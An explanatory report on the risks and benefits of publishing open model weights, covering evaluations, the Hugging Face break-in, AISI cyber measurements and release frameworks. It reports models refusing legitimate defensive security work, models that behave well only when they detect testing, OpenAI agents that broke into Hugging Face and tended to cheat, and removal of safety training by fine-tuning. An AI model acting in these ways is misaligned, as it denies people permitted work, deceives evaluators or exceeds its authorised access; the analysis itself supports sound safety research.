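As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A hosted model's API normally returns only the finished answer. Someone with the weights can record the activations, look for a pattern that appears whenever the model behaves in a certain way, and then change the pattern to see whether the behaviour changes too. This kind of research is called interpretability, and Tse and colleagues point out that some of it is impossible through an API.

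Interpretability could help identify models that behave well only because they detect that they are being tested. A researcher could look for activations that appear when a model treats a situation as a test, suppress them, and check whether the model then behaves worse. A tester who can only send prompts has to make the test more realistic, and the model may still detect it.

A person with the weights can also run any test, because no filter blocks the prompts and no company can close their account. Some of the most useful tests involve altering the model. Ordinary tests show only a minimum for how badly a model can behave, since a cleverer prompt might produce something worse. Tse and colleagues recommend that evaluators also fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible and then measure what it can do, a step they consider necessary before any open-weight release. Once the weights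 are public, outsiders can repeat the test to check the developer's result.

Published weights also stay the same. Two laboratories can confirm that they have identical files and repeat each other's experiments, while the developer of a closed model can change the service overnight. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Fable 5. Goldman (2026) reported that the company had covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and then withdrew the policy a day after the launch. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic had been silently lowering the quality of some answers, and after protests it openly passed requests for help with training frontier language models to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The article also reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, but no longer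 did so a few days later.

An outside researcher who tested Fable 5 that week could easily have measured something other than the full model without knowing it. This is less likely with open models, but it can still happen because people often compress the weights to run them on cheaper machines, and a compressed copy can behave slightly differently from the original.

### What the weights leave out

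A model's weights don't show what data it was trained on. Without that data, an outsider can't easily tell whether a high test score reflects skill or memorised answers, and can't repeat the training to check the developer's account of it. The weights also don't show which warnings the developer's staff saw, or why they chose to release the model anyway.

An open release lets outsiders learn more about a model, but it also leaves everyone, including the developer, knowing less about how people use it. The developer of a hosted service can search its records for signs of a cyberattack.

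Published weights let investigators run a model that has misbehaved, but do not give them the transcripts of its work, interviews with staff and training data that METR says they need. Outsiders with the weights of the models that attacked Hugging Face could have studied the models' tendency to cheat, but they would not have found the messages and files that the agents exchanged inside OpenAI. An open release also comes too late to reveal what a model does in the laboratory beforehand.

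A fully open-source release fills part of this gap. Outsiders can search the training data for dangerous material or test answers, as far as the developer has published or described the data, and anyone with enough computing power can try to repeat the training. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) suggests that many users of open-weight models would gain little from this extra information. That is probably true of a company building a product, but an auditor tracing the cause of a fault would gain a lot.

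Another option is supervised access, in which a developer lets chosen researchers study a model under agreed conditions. The table compares what each arrangement lets an outside examiner do.

| | Hosted service | Supervised access | Open weights | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study internal workings | No | If the developer agrees | Yes | Yes |
| Alter the model to find its worst behaviour | Only within the service's limits | If the developer agrees | Yes | Yes |
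| Search the training data | No | If the developer agrees | No | Often; at least a description |
| Read the developer's internal records | No | If the developer agrees | No | No |
| Keep access if the developer objects | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Supervised access can reveal the most, but only to people the developer accepts. The terms of METR's October review of Anthropic let the company veto publication. A law could reduce these weaknesses by letting a public body choose the examiners and protecting their right to publish.

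Developers can also give supervised access to a model first and publish its weights later. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work there. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then other users got access through an API. Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, so the partners could report serious faults while the company could still change the model. This sequence delays public scrutiny but keeps most of its benefit.

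### Faults in code and faults in weights

The signatories' main evidence that openness improves security comes from open-source software. A programmer who finds a flaw can usually point to the lines of code that cause it. The maintainers rewrite those lines, other programmers check the change, and the update protects everyone who installs it. This depends on someone looking for flaws. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, was in public code for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

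Faults in a model are harder to locate, because a harmful behaviour may depend on millions of weights that also do useful work. Developers can seldom repair it in one place, so they usually train the model further on examples of better behaviour, which may correct the cases in the examples but miss similar ones. The developer of a closed model can at least replace it for all its users at once, whereas users of an open model have to install the new version themselves. Tse and colleagues add that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to the many products that other companies build on it. The signatories' worry about single points of failure therefore applies to some open models too.

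The analogy also depends on who has to install the repair. If a web page can trick an AI agent into leaking passwords, the agent's user wants the repaired model and will probably install it, just as with ordinary software. But if the fault is that a model helps people write malware, the attacker would have to install the repaired version and has little reason to do so.

A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether a repair reaches every copy of a model. Suppose 1,000 people examine the model, 50 of them are attackers, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular fault. Somebody will almost certainly find it. If the first defender to find it can repair it for everyone, attackers benefit only if one of them finds it first, and the chance of that is about 5 per cent. If attackers can keep using the old copy, they benefit if any of them ever finds the fault, and the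 chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. Adding 9,000 defenders cuts the 5 per cent to half a per cent but does not change the 40 per cent. If a defender publishes the fault, attackers no longer have to look for it.

The argument that having many examiners makes a model safer is good for faults that harm the model's own users and much weaker for misuse. Supporters of open weights reasonably reply that closed models don't solve misuse either. Nvidia, which launched an Open Secure AI Alliance three days after the letter, wrote that these risks are "not unique to open systems", in a passage Axios quotes. Tse and colleagues note that customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service can sometimes override its safeguards.

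Defenders can also learn from a fault they can't repair. Once researchers understand how web pages hijack one open model, other developers can train their next models to resist the trick, and security teams can write filters for it. Old copies also become less useful in cyberattacks as defenders patch the software those copies can break into, though this doesn't apply to biology.

### Hugging Face's own defence

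The best-known test of whether defenders need open models came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated system that uses language models to sort security alerts first flagged the break-in, and staff then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events, many of them useless. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the attackers' actions had failed.

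Hugging Face's staff wanted AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. In a later account that Brookings quotes, Hugging Face named the models as Claude Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work".

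The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI in Beijing, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took them hours rather than the usual days. Because they ran the model themselves, no stolen credentials or attack data left the company.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes two people who drew broad conclusions from this. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to prepare before an attack happens by choosing and checking a capable model they can run themselves.

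Hugging Face's conclusion fits the evidence better than Sacks's. GLM-5.2 helped the staff understand the attack, but they don't report that it detected or stopped the attack. The case also provides little evidence about whether developers should publish the most capable models, because a model that was already public was good enough. Delangue and Sacks also had positions to defend, since Delangue's business depends on open models and Sacks was already campaigning against approval gates.

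Still, *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports similar refusals from Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when another team made security requests, including a scan of a program called OpenWorker. Defenders also have little time to work around such problems. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

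Closed developers could fix much of this by verifying the identity of security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. OpenAI already sorts its users in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI planned to limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. But a small company that applies to such a programme only once it is under attack may get access too late, and verified customers still have to send their secrets to somebody else's servers.

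A downloaded model avoids both problems if the defender has the hardware to run it. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure doubted that small companies had such hardware, and another answered that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", apparently meaning Nvidia's desktop AI computers.

Open release can also help attackers. Tse and colleagues agree that it can strengthen defences, but they think the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers. Hugging Face had experts on hand and finished in hours, but a water company with two technicians would adapt more slowly.

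### Secrecy about broken cryptography

At the end of 2026 a related dispute began over whether to publish dangerous discoveries made with AI. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

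The companies urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a newer scheme for digital signatures, and the other works on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither affects any system in use yet, whereas the attacks that Anthropic withheld might.

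Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people should trust a cryptographic system because it has survived serious attacks, not because nobody has tried to break it. She doubts that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate researchers would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. According to the essay's disclosure, she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

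Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite Goldwasser in their statement, had a reason to welcome her argument, since the US National Security Agency (NSA) was trying to slow AI work related to encryption. VandeHei (2026) likens this effort to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

Goldwasser's argument supports open research, but it doesn't necessarily support publishing weights. She would let researchers keep a dangerous discovery private while others prepare defences. If a company published the weights of the model that made the discovery, other people could use them to repeat it. Open-source programmers commonly report a serious flaw to a program's maintainers in private and publish the details once a patch is ready. The equivalent for a model that can break widely used cryptography is to hold back its weights until most users have switched to something stronger.

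Secrecy hinders defenders less here than it would have hindered Hugging Face, whose staff had to read the attack itself. A bank can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing how the attack on its old system works.

But the secret may not last long. If open models stay six months to a year behind public closed ones, and the companies' unreleased models reach the public early in 2027, a downloadable model that can find the same weaknesses could appear between mid-2027 and early 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI should have finished switching by then, but many hospitals and local governments probably won't have. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded and can decrypt later.

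Meanwhile the public has to trust the companies and the government about how serious the weaknesses are. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) stresses that even a major result in cryptography can be far from a practical way to break the encryption on real traffic. He also describes the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, which will review results that AI systems discover. The group could tell the public how urgent a weakness is without revealing how to exploit it, if the companies hand over all the details and can't veto what it publishes.

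## What an irreversible release adds to the danger

When the US government objected to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched the model off for every customer, added safeguards and switched it back on. If officials had found a serious danger in Kimi K3 that August, Moonshot could have closed its own service, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could have kept using them.

### What the developer gives up

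Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to monitor, restrict or withdraw it. A licence is a poor replacement for that control. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the example of Meta's open-weight models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

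Other people can also undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's researchers did this to their own gpt-oss model, and the resulting version almost never refused and was otherwise about as capable. An attacker doesn't need their skill, because one expert can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. People can even weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can wear down its safety training.

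Hardware requirements restore a little of the lost control. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so most people who want to use it have to rent machines or pay a company that hosts it. The hosting company can monitor its users, but a criminal group or a government with its own machines avoids that monitoring.

### Choosing the comparison

To estimate the marginal risk of a release, or the harm it adds, an assessor has to decide what attackers would otherwise have used.

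| Compared with | What the comparison shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Existing open models | Whether attackers gain anything they could not already download | Every release raises the baseline for the next |
| Closed models | Whether attackers gain more than they could by evading a company's safeguards | A company may catch them and cut them off |
| The internet | Whether the model helps more than searches, papers and videos | The answer depends on how well people use the model |
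| Human skill | Whether the model can replace an expert whom the attacker lacks | A high test score may not mean practical help |

Suppose attackers would succeed 10 times a year using the internet alone, 14 times with existing open models and 15 times with a new one. The new model's marginal risk is one successful attack a year compared with existing open models and five compared with the internet alone, so advocates and critics of a release can quote different figures and both be right. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that assessors often struggle to establish a shared baseline, and Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison.

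### How far open models lag

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. AISI published its first measurement of this lag for cyberattacks in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. A technical person with little security experience could do the easiest, while the hardest call for ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also a Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

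AISI also tested how well models could attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Anthropic model. AISI therefore put open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

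AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. The difference in price was more striking, with a full run at advertised rates costing about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro, though each would probably get less far.

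The lag may grow again. In April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match them. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on cyberattacks, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 had recently beaten some of the best American models at front-end coding, so an open model can be close to closed ones in everyday work and still be far behind in dangerous abilities. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with the attacks.

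The best closed models have improved since then. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted flaws. If open models follow four to seven months behind, people will be able to download a model with that ability by about the middle of 2027.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained versions of the model to do as much harm as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a capable attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that this attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch. They compared the harmful versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model,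 and with open models from three Chinese developers.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than a DeepSeek model. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

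OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI cited these findings among its reasons for releasing the model.

The study may have overstated the marginal risk. The researchers did not alter the Chinese models as they had altered gpt-oss, so an attacker's existing options were probably better than the scores suggest. But they trained gpt-oss on fairly small datasets and gave it simple tools, so a patient attacker might have got more out of it. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, although outsiders with the weights can now try to repeat the experiment.

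### Novices in a laboratory

A model that scores well on written questions may be little help to a novice in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The only laboratory training participants received was in safety.

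Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

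So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. At the rate Hong and colleagues observed, about 66 of 1,000 similar novices would succeed at the core tasks with only the internet. With AI, the number could be anywhere from about 16 to 173.

The trial used closed models, but without their filters they were a fair stand-in for open models of the same ability. If open models lag by no more than a year, people can now download comparable models. The trial is therefore mildly reassuring about novices using today's open models. It can't show how much a later model would help them, or how much a trained biologist would gain.

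### Attackers using open models

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It said attackers were combining widely available hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The tools worked quickly, searched thoroughly and cost little to run. The NCSC had earlier forecast that capable open models would probably make it easier for attackers to build such tools. As late as the start of November, however, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

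The NCSC's report is good evidence that attackers use open models, but it doesn't show how much harm the models add. The agency gave no counts and did not distinguish open models from resold access to closed ones. The marginal risk from open models is small if attackers who lost them would pay a reseller instead. It is larger if resellers charge much more or closed developers can shut the resellers down. The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

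### Small steps and a rising total

Wallace and colleagues added a warning to their favourable result that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if no single release looked like a big step. If each release raises the harm attackers can do by 5 per cent, 15 releases more than double it, and every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk.

A developer can reply that withholding its model would prevent only that model's 5 per cent, and almost none of that if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model. Defenders also improve between releases, so the total harm may not grow as fast as the models' abilities.

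That reply holds for one developer acting alone, but not for several taken together. Two companies that each compare their new model with the other's last one can keep raising the total risk for years without either reporting a large marginal risk. Comparing every release with a fixed point, such as the models people could download in January 2025, would reveal the increase. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a company deciding whether its own restraint would achieve anything, but a government setting a limit for everyone should look at the total.

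### The value of a delay

Suppose an equally capable model will be open elsewhere in T months. Withholding this one avoids some harm each month, h, and loses some benefit, b, so it is worth about

T × (h − b)

All the figures that follow are illustrative. If T is six months and h is $30 million a month, withholding gains $60 million when b is $20 million a month and loses $60 million when b is $40 million a month.

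T, the average wait until a rival publishes, affects how much the decision to publish matters, but not whether publishing does more good than harm. A developer who argues that a rival will publish soon anyway has therefore shown only that the decision matters little, not that publishing is right. Because T is an average, a small chance of a long wait raises it considerably. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival publishes in six months and a 20 per cent chance that it takes five years, the average is almost 17 months.

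The monthly harm, h, is also an average, and rare disasters can account for most of it. A one-in-10,000 chance each month of a disaster costing a trillion dollars adds $100 million to h. No trial with 153 participants could detect a risk that small.

The formula leaves out the repairs defenders can make during the delay. If six months of warning lets them make repairs that save $5 million a month for the next two years, withholding is worth another $120 million. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos depended on this kind of gain.

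It also leaves out the value of being able to change one's mind. Suppose b is $30 million, T is 12 months, and the harm is equally likely to be $5 million or $45 million a month. Suppose also that two months of study would reveal which.

- **Publish now.** The average gain is $5 million a month, or $60 million over the year.
- **Study first.** The developer gains nothing for two months, then publishes only if the harm is low. That happens half the time and brings $25 million a month for ten months, so the average gain is $125 million.
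- **Offer a hosted service now.** The developer earns the average gain for two months and shuts the service down if the harm turns out to be high. If the service brought the same benefits and harms as publication, this would be worth $135 million.

Publishing now looks worthwhile on average, but it is the worst of the three options because the developer can't act on what it later learns. The advantage of waiting shrinks if the study is unlikely to settle the question, and it can disappear if the harm becomes visible only after many people have the weights.

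### Whom a delay holds back

T differs from group to group. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders with little money often have none of these options, so withholding a model may delay them more than it delays the most dangerous attackers.

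Suppose a developer withholds a model, and well-equipped attackers take two months to find an equal one, legitimate users take eight and casual attackers take 12. If well-equipped attackers would have done $10 million of harm a month with the model and casual attackers $5 million, withholding it prevents $80 million of harm (2 × 10 + 12 × 5). If legitimate users would have gained $12 million a month, they lose $96 million (8 × 12), so publishing is better. But if casual attackers would have done $8 million of harm a month, withholding prevents $116 million (2 × 10 + 12 × 8) and is better.

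Commey's own model treats the wait for a substitute as random, with a constant chance of finding one at any moment. If a group finds substitutes at a yearly rate λ and the model is worth q to it, publishing now adds

q × e^(−λt)

to the capability the group can expect to have after t years. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year the attackers would still have a 39 per cent chance of lacking a substitute, and the defenders a 50 per cent chance. Publishing therefore adds more to the defenders if the model is equally useful to both. Casual attackers have so few other routes that they gain almost the full value, q.

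Commey then compares four policies on a single social welfare score, which includes the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and a one-time penalty for releases that nobody can recall. The table gives each policy's baseline score and how often it ranked first across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Best policy in |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% of combinations |
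| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the inputs for illustration, so the percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access won in 7.7 per cent of combinations with a narrower range of inputs and in 32.3 per cent with a wider range. The baseline also assumes that open release brings larger benefits than controlled access, an ordering Commey calls the most consequential structural assumption.

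Controlled access won in 2.5 per cent of combinations where casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent where it was in the highest. Safeguards that experts can remove may still be worth including, because they deter some casual attackers.

Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, although a release like Kimi K3 reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey's model is more useful as a list of what to measure than as a guide to any particular release. Nobody yet has good figures for how quickly different attackers find substitutes, or for how many people would start attacking only because an AI model was free.

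### Anthropic's position

The July letter's supporters accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, and Axios called the company the letter's most prominent holdout. Amodei replied on 27 July in Anthropic's "Our position on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse because the people he worries about probably don't run legitimate American businesses.

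Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. Openness makes little difference to this danger. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services. He therefore puts controls on chips and distillation ahead of any rule about weights.

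He would address misuse and misalignment by requiring the same testing for open and closed models. He rejects the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, mainly citing biology. A capable model might let somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Cybersecurity offers some support for his doubts too. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

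Even if open and closed models face the same tests, a closed model could pass where an equally capable open model fails. Testers could judge the closed model with its safeguards in place, but would have to judge the open model without them, because attackers can remove an open model's safeguards. Above some level of ability, no open model would pass until somebody invents safeguards that can't be removed, so Amodei's rule could stop the open release of frontier models without explicitly banning it. That may well be the right result for a model that can help make a pandemic virus, but supporters of the rule should admit that this result is likely.

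Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want independent testers, but it doesn't affect how long a vaccine takes.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it would be in China's interest too. Without that cooperation, American tests would delay the danger only until Chinese developers published an equally capable model.

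### Conditions for publishing

Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a model only when they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks, and to give wider access to models that prove safer. They complain that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. They also warn against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as proof of safety.

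The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 turns this idea into a procedure. A developer first estimates what a skilled attacker could get out of the model after altering it. It then considers who could obtain the model, where people would use it and how well society could withstand the harm. Based on these assessments, the framework places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
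|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if others remove the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Releases in stages, admits vetted researchers or offers a hosted service while it evaluates publication |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, for example in biology or cyberattacks | Suspends or postpones release |

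The thresholds are lower for open models than for closed ones, and they can change as society's defences improve. The framework is voluntary, and Z.AI, which helped write it, would judge its own releases.

A delay before publication helps only if defenders use it. In Commey's model, the chance that a typical defender with early access has protection working before attackers find a substitute, and before the weights become public, is

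μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish the work, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute and τ the length of the delay in years. With Commey's baseline values (2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ), a six-month delay succeeds about 60 per cent of the time and a one-year delay about 70 per cent. No delay, however long, gets above 72 per cent, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. Hiring more people to install repairs may then do more good than extending the delay.

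Actual delays have varied widely. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it, and gpt-oss on the day of its announcement. Moonshot waited 11 days to publish Kimi K3. If only selected defenders had had access during those 11 days, they would have had about a 7 per cent chance of finishing in time, by the same formula.

Better safeguards could make some of these delays unnecessary. Tse and colleagues consider it promising to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. A user can still supply the missing information later, however. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data and saw no substantial effect on the model's biology scores, which suggests that the filtering has to be thorough. Researchers are also trying to confine selected abilities to separate parts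 of a model so that a developer could publish the rest, but they have demonstrated this only at small scale.

If a developer discovers after publication that a model belonged in the red zone, it has to rely on other people. Websites that host models can take down copies, and companies that run the model for customers can check who those customers are, but neither step affects copies on people's own machines.

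## Market power, control and the pace of investment

Many supporters of open weights accept that published models will help some criminals. They see a greater danger in a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI and deciding who else may use it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whoever controls the most capable AI will gain a large economic, political and perhaps military advantage over everyone else.
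2. Few organisations can build such AI, so control will stay with them unless somebody spreads it deliberately.
3. Laws, elections and promises will not reliably restrain an organisation with that much of an advantage.
4. People who lose power in this way may never get it back.

The last premise resembles the main argument for caution, because both concern irreversible harm. A monopoly or dictatorship could be as hard to undo as the release of a model, so the risk of irreversible harm can be a reason for release as well as against it.

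The claim that few organisations can build advanced AI looks weaker than it once did. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Chinese AI companies have raised far less money than American ones. Yet Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came third on a broad index of model ability, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But all eight developers on Lambert's list of leaders have American or Chinese owners, so people in other countries still have good reason to take the claim seriously.

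Even people who accept the whole argument disagree about what to do with the weights. Buterin wants many more people to have them, while Amodei wants to keep the most powerful models away from authoritarian governments and criminals.

### Buterin on large and small coalitions

In his November essay, Buterin criticized Plan C, in which safety-minded companies build a lead and use it to make one system safe. He had medium confidence in his argument and thought anyone more confident about where AI is going was "totally crazy".

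Buterin finds Plan C hard to justify under either of two common expectations about AI. People who expect it to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did naturally want everyone to share it, and don't want a small group in one country to decide who becomes a "second-class, first-class and business-class citizen". Others think superintelligence could destroy the world in less than three years, and are horrified that people who agree with them are still building it.

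Buterin's moral test is to consider what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. He borrows it partly from Scott Alexander, who defends Plan C. In the 2010s Alexander distinguished asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Plan C does badly on this test because any company that considers itself responsible can adopt it. EconoTimes reports Buterin as arguing that if several did, each might treat the others' faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, and they would end up racing.

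Buterin blames a shift among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Roughly, a large-coalition thinker looks for arrangements that people with conflicting aims can all accept. Examples of this older ideal include open-source software and internet protocols that anyone can use without permission, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). A small-coalition thinker asks which trusted companies, countries or elites should be in charge. Buterin expects a small coalition to keep shrinking, because the pressure to stay ahead rewards secrecy and trusting fewer and fewer others. He thinks small-coalition thinking produces both Plan C and cruder calls for American dominance.

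He also doubts that the winners would share the gains. The major laboratories' redistribution plans focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim. Someone in Kenya who lost their job because of an American model couldn't vote for the politicians who tax its developer.

Alexander replied that asking only the better companies to stop is like asking Ukraine to surrender. Pace instead compares these companies to a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. The government would have to stop the militia as well as the cartels, even if the promise were sincere. Pace's comparison fits the concentration argument better, because people outside a leading AI company have no way to make it give up power later.

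Buterin makes a strong case against a race for sole control, but publishing weights is only one way to prevent it. He suggests another, a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between countries so that no single organisation held them all. Such a model would have several owners, but it would still be closed because the public couldn't download it.

### Amodei on who should not have the weights

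Amodei also worries about concentrated power, but he most fears an authoritarian government with better AI than America's, so he puts chip controls first. Anthropic reasons, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026), that China makes too few chips of its own to build stronger models than America's without American chips. To guard against criminals, Amodei relies on compulsory tests before models are released. Iaso, a software writer, thinks such tests amount to a ban on open weights.

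How much publishing a model changes the balance of power depends on who already has an equally good one and who has the chips to run it. A government with 100,000 specialised chips could run about 1,500 copies of Kimi K3, a published model, while a small company that rented the recommended minimum of 64 chips could run one.

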